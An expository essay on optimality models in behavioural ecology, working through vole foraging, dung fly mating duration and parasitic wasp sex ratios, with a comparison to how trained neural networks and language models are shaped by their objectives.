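# Optimality explanations of behaviour in evolved minds and trained neural networks

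## What an optimality explanation consists of

An optimality explanation accounts for a behaviour by showing that it is close to the best available for some purpose, and that some process shaped the animal, person or machine to do well at that purpose. For example, a vole may stay under cover while a hawk circles overhead. One explanation is that the hawk frightens it. Another is that voles that avoided hawks left more young than voles that ignored them, so the voles alive now descend mostly from careful ancestors. McNamara, Houston and Collins use this example in *Optimality Models in Behavioural Biology* to introduce the mathematics biologists use to turn explanations based on survival and offspring into predictions.

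Biologists have used optimality explanations since Darwin, mostly in words until the 1970s and with equations since. Cognitive scientists adopted them for memory, perception and reasoning, most explicitly in what the psychologist John Anderson named rational analysis. Researchers now apply them to artificial neural networks too, because these are literally products of optimisation, shaped by a training procedure that pushes a numerical score up or down. Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, in *The roots of rationality*, list six processes that can fit behaviour to its circumstances, from a few seconds of thinking to genetic evolution over millions of years.

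### The parts of an optimality model

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits spread when their bearers leave more surviving offspring than others do. It requires that individuals differ, that these differences are at least partly inherited through genes, and that they affect the number of surviving young. McNamara and colleagues add the condition that the present population's ancestors faced a situation similar to the one under analysis. Otherwise, the behaviour may be suited to past conditions that no longer exist.

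In the simplest treatment, fitness is the number of surviving offspring an individual can expect over its lifetime if it follows a given strategy. This measure counts a starved fledgling the same as a fat one and leaves out the advantage of breeding early in a growing population. An adaptation is a trait that selection has spread because of what it does for its bearers. Biologists also use the word for the process by which such traits spread.

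An optimality model has four parts. The strategy set lists the behaviours that the model treats as possible. The currency is the quantity that the model takes to be maximised, such as surviving offspring, or food gained per minute. Constraints are limits on what the animal can do, know or become. The optimum is the strategy that scores highest in the currency, given those limits. Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, writes the whole problem in one line:

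max *f*(φ), φ ∈ Φ

Here φ is a phenotype (an organism's observable traits, including its behaviour), Φ is the set of phenotypes that physiology, physics and available information permit, and *f* gives the success of each phenotype. Grafen points out that someone can write the problem down without claiming that a real population has solved it.

McNamara and colleagues work the vole's problem through. Let *V*(*r*) be the number of surviving offspring that a vole can still expect if it reaches the next moment with energy reserves *r*. A vole with reserves *x* that stays under cover burns one unit and has *x* − 1 left. If it comes out, a predator kills it with probability *z*. If it survives, it eats a food item worth *e* units and ends up with *x* + *e* − 1. Coming out is the better choice when

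*V*(*x* + *e* − 1) − *V*(*x* − 1) > *z* · *V*(*x* + *e* − 1)

The left side is the number of future offspring the meal adds. The right side is the chance of death multiplied by the number of future offspring the vole would lose by dying. Offspring are the common currency because there is no other obvious way to compare calories with death.

To illustrate the rule, suppose the food is worth 3 units, the risk of death is 10%, and *V* rises steeply at first and then flattens: *V*(1) = 1, *V*(4) = 3, *V*(7) = 4, *V*(10) = 4.3. A hungry vole with 2 units in reserve gains 2 expected offspring from the meal and loses 0.3 to the risk of death, so it should go out. A well-fed vole with 8 units gains 0.3 and loses 0.43, so it should stay. If the risk is halved, the well-fed vole's expected loss falls to about 0.22, so it should go out too. In general, when *V* flattens like this, there is a critical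 level of reserves below which the vole should go out, and that level drops as the danger grows.

A biologist can calculate the values of *V* by working backwards from dusk. The first step is to assign a value to each level of reserves at dusk (zero if the animal will starve overnight, some constant if it will survive until dawn). The biologist then works out the best action just before dusk and continues back through the day. This method, called dynamic programming, produces a strategy that gives the best action for every level of reserves at every hour.

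Sometimes the best choice depends on what others do. For example, a parent's prospects after deserting its brood depend on how many other adults are free to mate. In such cases, biologists look for an evolutionarily stable strategy, which is a strategy that causes any rare alternative to decline once nearly the whole population follows it.

Much of the potential error in an optimality explanation comes from its currency and constraints. Few field workers can count lifetime offspring, so many models of feeding use energy intake instead and assume, as *Optimality Explanations* notes, that it is directly related to fitness. Constraints matter because selection works through small steps. Potochnik (2008), in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, gives the hypothetical example of kangaroos that would do better running on two legs than leaping. They would still be unlikely to evolve running,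 because the early stages of the change would make them worse at moving around. A model that included running in the strategy set would give an optimum that a kangaroo population would be unlikely to reach.

A biologist can also rescue a failed model too easily by adding constraints. Bhui and colleagues mention the long-standing worry that, without clear limits, anything can count as optimal in some form. A constraint added only after the prediction has failed needs independent evidence.

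### The phenotypic gambit

The vole's inequality compares behaviours without representing genes. The modeller finds the best behaviour and assumes that the details of inheritance will not stop selection from reaching it. Grafen named this assumption the phenotypic gambit.

The bet can fail because inheritance can prevent selection from giving everybody the best phenotype. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects a person against severe malaria, while two copies cause a serious blood disease. Where malaria is common, people with one copy do best, so selection can keep the gene common. But when two carriers have children, on average a quarter of the children inherit two copies and another quarter inherit none.

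Biologists have disagreed about how safe the gambit is in general. Mathematical population geneticists showed in the 1960s that selection can lower the average fitness of a population, and many concluded that selection maximises nothing useful. Grafen replies that their proofs address a different problem. They treat average fitness as a function of the gene frequencies in a whole population, whereas a field biologist asks which of the phenotypes open to an individual would do best. He then proves links between changes in gene frequency and maximisation by individuals, first under very simple assumptions (no chance events, no social behaviour, a phenotype that depends on genotype alone) and then with uncertainty added. These proofs answer the objection that talk of maximising fitness makes no sense, but they do not establish whether a particular population has reached its optimum.

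Rubin (2016), in *The phenotypic gambit*, uses evolutionary game theory to argue that the way genotypes map onto phenotypes can qualitatively change the course of evolution, and that allowing more time does not reliably restore the predicted result. *Recombinant inbred systems can advance research in behavioral ecology* accepts that biologists can measure the costs and benefits of a behaviour without genetics, but cites cases in which the gambit's predictions were wrong. *The inclusive fitness controversy* seems to take the reasonable position, which is to treat the gambit literally as an opening bet.

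Explaining flexible behaviour as optimal requires a further assumption. An animal that learns reaches its solution within its own lifetime, through its psychological mechanisms. In *Exposing the behavioral gambit*, Fawcett, Hamblin and Giraldeau (2013) object that standard optimality models tacitly assume these mechanisms never prevent the animal from behaving optimally.

### Function and mechanism

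The two answers about the vole are compatible, because fear is the mechanism and avoiding death is the function. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr made this kind of distinction standard in biology. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, Mayr (1961) asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire set off south on the night of 25 August, and listed four equally legitimate causes. One was that the bird eats insects and would starve there in winter, which does not explain what happened in the warbler that night.

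Mayr distinguished proximate causes from ultimate causes. *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* (Laland, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) defines a proximate cause as an immediate, mechanical influence on a trait, such as the effect of day length on a hormone in a bird's brain. An ultimate cause is historical and explains why the organism has this trait rather than another, often by way of natural selection. Laland and colleagues think the division works well for migration and badly elsewhere. Bird migration does not change the seasons, but earthworms alter the soil they live in, and the altered soil then exerts selection on later earthworms. The earthworms' behaviour is therefore part of the ultimate explanation as well as the thing being explained.

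The neuroscientist David Marr drew a similar distinction for any system that processes information. His computational level describes what problem the system solves and why that is the right problem. Two other levels describe the procedure the system follows and the physical parts that carry it out. A cash register, for example, adds, but it could do so in decimal or binary, and with gears or transistors. Marr's computational level overlaps with Mayr's ultimate causes but is not the same, because one can describe the problem a device solves without knowing anything about its history.

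The difference between a behaviour's function and its mechanism is most visible when circumstances change. Animals mostly choose by simple rules, which approximate the optimum under natural conditions but can fail badly outside them. For example, many birds prefer to incubate the largest egg available. This rule probably works well in the wild, but experimenters can get the birds to sit on objects far too large to be eggs. McNamara and colleagues conclude that anyone using an optimality model to predict an animal's behaviour should observe the animal in the environment where the behaviour evolved.

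### Neural networks and their training

An artificial neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the output to the next layer. The network's architecture specifies how many units it has and how they are connected. The weights determine what a network with that architecture does, and a large network has billions of them.

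Nobody sets the weights by hand. They start out random, and training adjusts them to improve a score, the training objective. Often the score is a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are, so that lower is better. For each weight *w*, calculus gives the rate at which the loss *L* would change if *w* changed slightly. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

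*w*(new) = *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

The factor η sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this step on successive batches of examples, and the training distribution is the range those examples come from.

A language model is a network that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next token, which may be a fragment of a word). Its loss on one word is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6, so confident mistakes produce large losses. To generate text, a program picks a word according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. After the main training, developers usually add a shorter phase to make the model follow instructions.

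Reinforcement learning suits problems where nobody can supply the right answer for each step. The network, which researchers call an agent in this setting, acts in an environment such as a game and receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more probable. The agent's actions partly determine which situations it meets, and so what it trains on next, a loop like the one between the earthworms and their soil. The method is closely related to the backward calculation for the vole, and Frankenhuis et al. (2019) recommend it to behavioural ecologists for environments too complex for dynamic programming.

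A biologist's model and a trained network look rather alike. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) adapts Anderson's account of cognitive problems to describe this similarity for language models, and the table compares the language model case with the vole.

| Optimality model | For the vole | Trained network | For a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | Expected surviving offspring | Training objective | Low loss on the next word |
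| Environment | Ground with food, cover and hawks | Training distribution | Internet text |
| Strategy set and constraints | Stay or emerge; no food under cover | Architecture | What a network of that design can compute |

The match is a proposal to be tested, and it is closer in some rows than in others. The currency is clearer for the network, because an engineer wrote the objective down, while a biologist has to infer what selection favoured. The match is weaker in the bottom row, because a large architecture can compute a very wide range of functions, and many of them may score equally well on the training examples but differ on other inputs. Which of these functions training reaches depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to arrive at some solutions rather than others. Gradient descent may also stop short of the best solution the architecture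 allows. Anyone who predicts a network's behaviour from its objective alone is therefore betting that the details of training can be ignored, much as Grafen bet that the details of inheritance could be.

### Three claims an optimum may support

When behaviour matches a calculated optimum, researchers variously conclude that the optimum predicts the behaviour, that it explains why the behaviour exists, or that it reveals the mechanism or goal inside the system. Each conclusion needs its own evidence, whether the system is a dung fly or a language model.

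Prediction is the easiest to check. The vole model implies that extra food should make voles more cautious, and a biologist can test this by putting out food. The test is most informative when the test conditions played no part in building the model. McNamara and colleagues want their models to give a general understanding of the behaviour that selection produces, and do not aim to predict exact figures.

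Explaining why the behaviour exists also requires its history. Suppose that voles learned caution individually, each after a few narrow escapes. The model might still correctly predict that hungry voles take more risks, but it would be wrong to say that selection had built in this particular caution. The calculation identifies the fittest available option, not the steps by which it evolved. Potochnik distinguishes two ways of using such a model. In the strong use, the biologist claims that selection was the only important influence on the trait. This claim belongs to adaptationism, the family of views that give natural selection the leading role in explaining traits. In the weak use, the biologist claims only that the model correctly represents the part that selection played. Potochnik argues that biologists mostly intend the weak use, since they put their effort into testing the assumed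 benefits and the heritability of the trait and seldom check whether it is exactly at the optimum. The weak use withstands many of the objections to adaptationism. It is also harder to refute, because it tolerates some misfit between model and animal.

The internal mechanism behind a behaviour is the hardest thing to infer from an optimum. No vole computes its expected number of offspring. A creature that came out when hungry and hid when frightened could follow the calculated strategy closely without representing anything in the inequality, and so could creatures with quite different nervous systems. Similarly, a very low loss means that a language model predicts text well, but it doesn't establish how the model does so or whether it has anything that deserves to be called a goal. Researchers who study networks have an advantage over those who study voles because they can read every weight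 and change any of them to see what happens, but a list of billions of numbers is far from an explanation of how the network works.

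## How long dung flies mate

The yellow dung fly, *Scathophaga stercoraria*, mates and lays its eggs around fresh cattle dung. Males arrive within minutes of the dung landing, far outnumber the females, and seize each female as she flies in. The pair copulates for about 36 minutes, usually in the grass, and then moves to the dung, where the male stays on the female's back for about 16 more minutes while she lays. Then she leaves and he looks for another mate. *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly* (Simmons, Parker and Hosken, 2020) reviews half a century of research on these habits, which began with the zoologist Geoffrey Parker in the 1960s. The research gave biologists an early chance to compare a calculated optimum with behaviour timed in the field.

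The question is why a mating lasts 36 minutes. Nearly every female arrives with enough sperm from earlier matings to fertilise at least four batches of eggs. A new male therefore gains eggs only by displacing his rivals' sperm, and the longer he copulates, the more he displaces. But he can't look for another female while he is with this one. In an optimality model, the strategy set is the range of possible copulation durations, and the currency is eggs fertilised per minute of reproductive activity.

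### The measurements

Parker needed to know how many more eggs a male fertilises by mating for longer, but he had no genetic markers to establish paternity. *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two “Seminal” Publications* (Parker, 2021) describes how he irradiated some males with cobalt-60 instead. Their sperm could still fertilise eggs, but the eggs did not hatch. When a female mated with one normal male and one irradiated male, the proportion of eggs that hatched showed what share each male had fertilised. By interrupting matings at different times, Parker found that a male's share rises quickly at first and then levels off. On average, the last male to mate fertilised over 80% of the eggs still to be laid.

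A simple formula describes the curve:

*g*(*t*) = 1 − *e*^(−*ct*)

Here *g* is the fraction of the eggs that the male fertilises after copulating for *t* minutes, and *c* is the rate at which he displaces sperm. The formula follows if new sperm enter the female's stores at a steady rate, mix quickly with the sperm already there and push out an equal amount. The male then displaces the same fraction of the remaining rival sperm each minute. *Dimensionless invariants from foraging theory's marginal value theorem* (Charnov and Parker, 1995) puts *ct* at about 2.2 for a completed mating, which gives the last male about 89% of the eggs. For a mating of 36 minutes, *c* is therefore about 0.061, so the male displaces roughly 6% of the remaining rival sperm each minute.

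The model also needs the time a male spends between matings, searching for a female and guarding her while she lays, which Parker estimated from field observations. He found that males in the population he studied fertilised an average of 0.23 eggs per minute of reproductive activity. At that rate, a male who guards for 16 minutes gives up the chance to fertilise nearly four eggs.

Other behaviour suggests that this currency is sensible. Soon after a dropping lands, searching males spread over the dung and nearby grass in proportion to the females arriving in each place, so a male does about equally well wherever he searches. Potochnik cites a similar result for how long males wait at a dropping before moving on. Parker measured how often females arrived at droppings of different ages and how long males took to find a new dropping, and the figures implied that males who left early and males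 who left late had the same reproductive opportunity.

### The marginal value theorem

A bird feeding in a bush faces much the same problem as the fly, because berries become harder to find the longer it stays. The ecologist Eric Charnov published a general solution, the marginal value theorem, in 1976, and Parker and R. A. Stuart published their own treatment the same year.

Let τ be the time spent searching and guarding for each mating. One full cycle then takes *t* + τ minutes and brings in *g*(*t*), so the male's long-run rate of gain is

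*R*(*t*) = *g*(*t*) / (*t* + τ)

The best duration is the one that makes *R* as large as possible. Differentiating gives

*R*′(*t*) = [*g*′(*t*)(*t* + τ) − *g*(*t*)] / (*t* + τ)²

This is zero when

*g*′(*t*) = *g*(*t*) / (*t* + τ)

The left side is the male's current rate of gain, and the right side is his average rate over the whole cycle, including the unproductive part. Staying raises his average while the left side is larger and lowers it once the left side is smaller, so he should leave when the two are equal. The theorem also implies that males should stay longer where females are harder to find, because a larger τ lowers the average rate and the current rate takes longer to fall to it.

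For the dung fly, *g*′(*t*) is *ce*^(−*ct*), and the condition simplifies to

*e*^(*ct*) = 1 + *c*(*t* + τ)

This has to be solved numerically. Simmons and colleagues give the model's prediction as 42 minutes. With *c* at 0.061, that corresponds to a τ of about 155 minutes of searching and guarding for each mating. The table uses these values to show how a male would do if he copulated for other lengths of time.

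| Minutes of copulation | Share of eggs fertilised | Batches of eggs fertilised per 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 2.77 |
| 20 | 71% | 4.03 |
| 30 | 84% | 4.54 |
| 36 (observed) | 89% | 4.66 |
| 42 (predicted) | 92% | 4.69 |
| 50 | 95% | 4.65 |
| 75 | 99% | 4.30 |

### Six minutes too short

The flies stop mating about six minutes earlier than the model predicts. This is 14% of the predicted duration, but it lowers a male's rate of gain by less than 1%, because the curve is almost flat near its top. Selection acts on differences in success, so it has very little to act on here. A male that stopped at 20 minutes would lose about 14% of his rate of gain.

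The prediction is also less exact than a figure of 42 minutes suggests. If searching and guarding took 95 minutes instead of 155, the best duration would be 36 minutes, which matches the observed duration. But Simmons and colleagues put the last male's average share at around 80%. If 80% rather than 89% is the right figure for a 36-minute mating, the same equation gives about 52 minutes. Parker's description of the observed duration as "in the general area predicted" seems about right.

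A male maximising the share of each batch of eggs he fertilised would stay for well over an hour, and one maximising the number of females he mated with would leave within minutes. The flies do neither, which is better evidence for the currency than the closeness of the observed 36 minutes to the predicted 42.

The gap might also have a biological cause. For instance, the calculation covers only the male's interests, while the female already has sperm and could start laying within 16 minutes of arriving. If females partly controlled the duration, it would probably be shorter than the male's optimum. However, the females that violently shake males off mostly have no eggs ready to lay. Simmons and colleagues report that accepting males at the dropping, where a female who resisted would face one after another, saves her about 50 minutes per laying cycle at average male densities.

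The best duration for one male might also depend on what the other males do. Parker's first model, from 1970, allowed for this and predicted a range that included the observed duration. When he and his colleagues later added this dependence to the marginal value calculation, the predicted duration hardly changed.

### The later refinements

From the 1990s onwards, researchers asked whether the model could also explain why some matings last longer than others. This is a harder test than predicting the average, which a model could get right by luck.

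Small males copulate for longer than large ones. To see why the theorem predicts this, write *x* for the product *ct*. The condition for the optimum becomes

*e*^*x* = 1 + *x* + *c*τ

so *x* depends only on the product *c*τ. A large male transfers sperm faster, which raises *c*. He also wins more fights over females, which shortens the time he needs to find and guard one and so lowers τ. If these effects roughly cancel, *x* is the same for males of all sizes, and a male with a higher *c* reaches it sooner. Charnov and Parker found that *ct* was indeed roughly constant, with large and small males fertilising about the same share of eggs.

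*On the copulation duration of the yellow dung fly (scathophaga stercoraria)* (1994) presents a rival model that assumes males maximise their success per day and tracks their sperm reserves. It predicts that larger males should copulate for longer, but they actually copulate for less time. Because the model changed both the currency and the constraints, its failure doesn't show which of the two was wrong.

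Parker's model also predicted considerably longer matings for very small males than those observed. The error appears to have come from the assumption that sperm went straight into the female's storage organs. Microscopy and isotope-labelled sperm showed that they first enter a separate chamber, and that movements of the female's ducts then carry them into storage. A simulation of this route, using measured values, came close to the observed durations for males of every size. So the modellers did change a constraint after a prediction had failed, but their evidence for the change did not come from the durations they were trying to explain.

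The model needed a similar correction for female size. A larger female carries more eggs, which makes longer copulation more worthwhile. She also has larger sperm stores, so a male takes longer to displace the same proportion of the sperm in them. With both effects included, the model matched the observed increase in duration with female size, in both slope and level. It did slightly worse for take-overs, in which a male seizes a female who has already laid some of her eggs. Males copulate longer when more eggs remain, but the model predicts a little steeper increase than was observed.

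The model seems to make a less definite prediction for matings away from dung, which could be shorter or longer. If males are equally likely to meet virgins at and away from dung, these matings should be shorter, because the female will probably mate again before she lays. If searching away from dung is an alternative tactic used by males who do badly at the dropping, the matings should probably be longer, because females take longer to find. Experimental matings without dung were 10% longer, and Simmons and colleagues favour the second account. Without separate evidence about where males meet virgins, this result does little to support the model.

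Another problem is that matings with virgins last as long as any others, even though virgins carry no rival sperm and so a male should need only about 11 minutes with one. Adding the constraint that males can't recognise virgins would account for this, but the main evidence for that constraint is the failed prediction itself. The error has little effect on the predicted average mating time, since only about 3% of the females arriving at droppings are virgins.

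Parker's work covered guarding from the start, explaining it with a separate calculation in the same currency. At average densities, a searching male runs into a laying pair about once a minute, and a guarding male loses the female in only 20–25% of the struggles that follow. A male that left straight after copulating would save 16 minutes, but another male would soon seize the female and displace most of his sperm. As males become more crowded, both strategies become less successful, but the success of males that don't guard falls much faster.

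### Gould and Lewontin's critique

While this work was under way, the evolutionary biologists Gould and Lewontin (1979) attacked the style of reasoning behind it in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. They objected that the adaptationist programme, as they called it, rested on faith in natural selection as an optimising agent.

Gould and Lewontin's title refers to St Mark's Basilica in Venice, where a dome rests on rounded arches. Wherever two of these arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Anyone who puts a dome on rounded arches gets these spaces, whether or not there is a use for them, though the mosaics in St Mark's fit them so well that a visitor might suppose the architect made the spaces to hold them. Gould and Lewontin argued that many features of organisms are by-products of this kind, so a feature's present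 usefulness doesn't show why it arose. The title also refers to Dr Pangloss, the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide* who thinks noses exist to hold up spectacles.

Gould and Lewontin also complained that adaptationists divide an organism into separate traits and propose a story about selection for each. If a trait looks imperfect, adaptationists explain it as a compromise with some other trait, so even imperfection becomes a product of adaptation. Gould and Lewontin wanted biologists to treat organisms as integrated wholes, limited by their ancestry and by how they develop. They also objected that when one adaptive story fails, its supporters rarely consider that the trait may not be an adaptation and instead look for another adaptive story, which they can always find if it only has to be plausible.

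A by-product explanation is a serious alternative for part of the dung fly evidence. If every male transferred a fixed relative amount of sperm and then stopped, small males would take longer because they transfer sperm more slowly, and *ct* would be constant without males adjusting to the time searching takes. The results on male size therefore can't distinguish the optimality model from this simpler account. The take-overs are more useful, because a male who copulates longer when more eggs remain is responding to what he stands to gain.

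The objection to analysing traits separately also has some force here. The early models assumed that the male controls how long mating lasts, and they treated the female's body as a container. The revised account of the anatomy showed that her movements help determine how quickly his sperm displaces his rivals' sperm.

Research on the same fly also shows how measurement can stop researchers from replacing one story with another. In the 1990s some researchers proposed that females choose among the sperm they have stored, after finding that larger males fertilised more eggs even when every mating lasted 20 minutes. But larger males transfer more sperm in that time, which explains the result without any choice by the female. A second proposal was that females pick sperm carrying versions of an enzyme gene suited to sunny or shaded dung. Later field studies, including one in which researchers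 shaped the droppings to have a sunny side and a shady side, did not find the effect. Simmons and colleagues consider the claims unsubstantiated, but they are not neutral, because they defended the simpler explanation in that dispute.

John Maynard Smith, who did much to bring game theory into biology, had already considered Lewontin's earlier criticisms in a 1978 review and thought the most damaging was that optimality models are hard to test. He and Parker answered more fully in 1990. They said that modellers assume an optimum to test particular ideas about what selection favours and what limits the animal, not to show that selection produces optimal solutions. If the prediction fails, one of those ideas is probably wrong.

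This is a fair description of the dung fly research, in which a wrong prediction for small males coincided with a wrong assumption about anatomy. But the critics are partly right, because if researchers never question whether an optimum exists, no mismatch can count against it. The reply works only where independent evidence supports a correction, as it did for the route of the sperm.

### What kind of adaptationism the flies support

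People who argue about adaptationism are often arguing about different claims. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, separates them as follows:

- Empirical adaptationism holds that selection is so powerful and so widespread that biologists can largely predict and explain the results of evolution from selection alone.
- Explanatory adaptationism holds that the apparent design of organisms is the central problem of biology and that selection is the solution. This could be true even if selection were responsible for very little of what happens in evolution.
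- Methodological adaptationism is advice to researchers to begin by looking for adaptation, whatever they eventually find.

Godfrey-Smith argues that none of these kinds of adaptationism logically implies another. For example, he reads Richard Dawkins as mostly defending the explanatory kind, since Dawkins accepts that most genetic change at the molecular level may not be due to selection. Gould and Lewontin attacked the empirical and methodological kinds.

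The dung fly supports methodological adaptationism most clearly. Starting from an optimum led researchers to measure search times and sperm displacement, and the errors in their predictions were informative. The fly is also one favourable case for empirical adaptationism, but a single species can't establish how common such cases are. *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism* (Orzack and Sober, 1994) proposed a way to test the general claim across many traits. The fly has no bearing on explanatory adaptationism, which is a judgement about which questions matter most.

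Novick, in *One Kind of Adaptationism*, doubts that the three kinds of adaptationism can be separated in practice. On this view, arguments for the empirical and methodological kinds depend on having already decided that adaptation is most worth explaining. An optimality model can explain why one available variant beat the others, but not why other variants were never available. The marginal value theorem, for instance, explains why a male copulates for about 36 minutes rather than 10 or 75. The explanation assumes that females store sperm and that males displace it at about 6% a minute, and a biologist interested in development might think those facts need explaining more. This limits what the model explains, but it doesn't make the explanation of copulation time wrong.

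Potochnik distinguishes between strong and weak uses of optimality models. The strong use treats selection as the only important influence, so it requires an exact match and an explanation for any variation that the model does not predict. The dung fly model does not meet that standard. The average is six minutes out, the take-over slope is too steep, and males spend far longer with virgins than predicted. The evidence for the weak use is good, because researchers measured the gains and losses directly and the model then got several patterns roughly right. Potochnik also describes a still weaker use, in which a model explores what selection might have done. The dung fly work had gone beyond that by the time Parker had his fertilisation curve.

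The weak use still depends on selection having shaped the behaviour, and an experiment provides some support for this. Researchers kept some populations of dung flies under enforced monogamy and let females in others mate with several males. Males from the populations with multiple mating evolved larger testes and fertilised more eggs when they were the last to mate. Competition between sperm can therefore change male dung flies within a few generations, but the experiment did not examine the length of copulation.

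How a male decides when to stop is much less clear. Mating duration increases with female size as the model predicts, so Simmons and colleagues suggest that males judge a newly arrived female by her size and do not assess her eggs directly. After a take-over, a male may go by how swollen the female's abdomen is, since it shrinks noticeably as she lays. Either cue could bring him close to the optimal duration without his remembering how long his last search took.

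## Sex ratios in parasitic wasps

The best proportion of sons for a wasp mother to produce depends heavily on what other mothers do, because a son's chances of mating fall as other sons become more common. A male dung fly's best copulation time, by contrast, barely depends on what other males do. Much of the evidence on these sex ratios comes from *Nasonia vitripennis*, a small wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae, which its young eat. A mother stores sperm and can fertilise each egg or not. Fertilised eggs become daughters and unfertilised eggs become sons, so the strategy set is every proportion of sons from 0 to 100%.

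### Fisher's argument for equal investment

The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher explained in 1930 why most animals produce about as many males as females. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so all the males of a generation together have exactly as many offspring as all the females. If there are 20 males for every 80 females, the average male has four times as many offspring as the average female, and parents with an inherited tendency to produce sons have more grandchildren. The tendency spreads and males become more common, but the advantage disappears as the numbers become equal. If males outnumber females, parents who tend to produce daughters have more grandchildren.

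Strictly, the total effort that parents put into each sex becomes equal. If a son takes twice as much effort to raise as a daughter, the population settles at one son for every two daughters.

Hamilton (1967) points out in *Extraordinary Sex Ratios* that Fisher's argument still applies to species in which one male mates with many females, even though producing fewer males might seem to save effort. He gives bark beetles as an example. In some species, a male cuts a chamber under the bark and up to eight females join him, while many other males die without mating. These beetles still produce equal numbers of sons and daughters, and Hamilton knew of only one possible exception.

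### Brothers that compete for mates

Fisher assumed that males compete for mates across the whole population. Hamilton modelled males that compete only near where they hatched. In his model, *n* mated females lay their eggs on a patch, such as a fly pupa. Their offspring mate only with one another there, and the mated daughters fly off to find new patches. If a mother is alone on the patch, her sons compete only with their brothers. Once she has enough sons to fertilise all her daughters, an extra son adds no grandchildren and takes the place of a daughter.

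Suppose every mother lays the same number of eggs, which we can count as one brood. One mother produces a proportion *x* of sons and each of the others produces *s*. The patch then contains *M* = *x* + (*n* − 1)*s* broods' worth of sons and *n* − *M* of daughters. The mother's fitness *W* is the number of her own daughters plus the number of daughters on the patch that her sons fertilise:

*W* = (1 − *x*) + (*x*/*M*)(*n* − *M*) = 1 − 2*x* + *nx*/*M*

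Differentiating with respect to *x* gives

d*W*/d*x* = −2 + *n*(*n* − 1)*s*/*M*²

At the stable proportion, a mother gains nothing by producing slightly more or fewer sons than the others. The derivative must therefore be zero when *x* = *s*, which makes *M* equal to *ns*:

(*n* − 1)/(*ns*) = 2, so *s* = (*n* − 1)/2*n*

| Mothers on the patch (*n*) | Stable proportion of sons, (*n* − 1)/2*n* | Corrected for wasp inheritance |
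|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (in practice, just enough to fertilise her daughters) | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | 21% |
| 5 | 40% | 38% |

As *n* grows, the proportion approaches Fisher's 50%.

Hamilton knew that the formula was approximate. In a computer simulation with wasp inheritance and two mothers per patch, the stable proportion of males was between 20.5% and 21.5%, and Hamilton could not explain why it was below the formula's 25%. Taylor and Bulmer (1980), in *Local Mate Competition and the Sex Ratio*, derived the equilibrium for both kinds of inheritance. For wasps it is (*n* − 1)(2*n* − 1)/[*n*(4*n* − 1)], which gives 21.4% for two mothers. The difference comes from inbreeding. When brothers and sisters mate, a daughter can receive copies of her mother's genes through her father as well, whereas a son has no father. Daughters are therefore worth slightly more to the mother than the simple calculation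 implies.

### Stable strategies and average fitness

Hamilton called the stable proportion "unbeatable". Biologists now call it an evolutionarily stable strategy. Write *W*(*x*, *s*) for the fitness of a rare mother who produces a proportion *x* of sons in a population where everyone else produces *s*. The strategy *s*\* is evolutionarily stable if

*W*(*x*, *s*\*) < *W*(*s*\*, *s*\*) for every *x* other than *s*\*

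(A fuller definition also deals with ties.) Under the simple formula, with two mothers on each patch, each mother has a fitness of 1.5 if all mothers produce 25% sons. A rare mother that produces 50% sons has a fitness of 1.33, and one that produces no sons has a fitness of 1.

A population can be stable in this sense without having the highest average fitness possible. If every mother produced only 5% sons, more daughters would be available to found new patches, and each mother's fitness would be 1.9. But a rare mother producing 25% sons in that population would have a fitness of 2.17, because her sons would fertilise most of the daughters on the patch, including her neighbour's. Her descendants would spread until nearly every mother produced 25% sons and average fitness had fallen to 1.5. Hamilton therefore warns against calling such a strategy optimal without qualification, because it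 is best only when the others use it too.

The stable proportion of sons also depends on whose genes control it. In species where males carry a Y chromosome, fathers pass it only to sons, so producing daughters does not spread the genes on it. Hamilton calculated that, under the same local competition, the proportion would settle at (*n* − 1)/*n* if the Y chromosome controlled it, which is twice as many sons. With mating across the whole population, a Y chromosome that produced only sons would spread until there were no females. In Hamilton's calculation, one male in a thousand carried this chromosome at the start, and the population died out in about 15 generations.

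### Tests in beetles, wasps and figs

Hamilton listed 26 species or groups of insects and mites in which brothers usually mate with sisters and males are scarce. In one fig wasp, about 9% of a typical brood are male. In the mite *Acarophenax tribolii*, a brood usually has a single male, who mates with his sisters and dies before he is born. The list shows that the predicted combination of sibling mating and scarce males exists, but it is a weak test because Hamilton chose the cases for having it. Comparisons between related beetles are more useful. In a bark beetle with the kind of local mating Hamilton described, 21 of 196 beetles were male, compared with 26 of 58 in a related species whose young disperse before they mate.

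An experiment can go further by changing the number of mothers. H. G. Wylie found in 1966 that *Nasonia* females produced 20% sons under control conditions, and 59% when another wasp had already laid in the host and other females were walking on it. Crowding could also have raised the proportion of sons, because male larvae survive it better than female larvae, so Wylie moved eggs to prevent it. Hamilton thought the change was in the right direction but 59% was too high, because when two females lay equal broods one after the other, the second should never produce more than 25% sons, whatever the first has done.

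The limit of 25% depends on the broods being equal. Suppose the first female's brood has a proportion *s* of sons, and the second female lays *k* times as many eggs. Repeating Hamilton's calculation gives the second female's best proportion of sons as

*x* = [√(*s*(1 + *k*)/2) − *s*]/*k*

with a maximum of 100%. If 10% of the first brood are sons, a second female who lays as many eggs as the first should produce about 22% sons. If she lays a quarter as many, she should produce 60%, and if she lays a tenth as many, she should produce only sons, because they will find plenty of the other female's daughters to fertilise.

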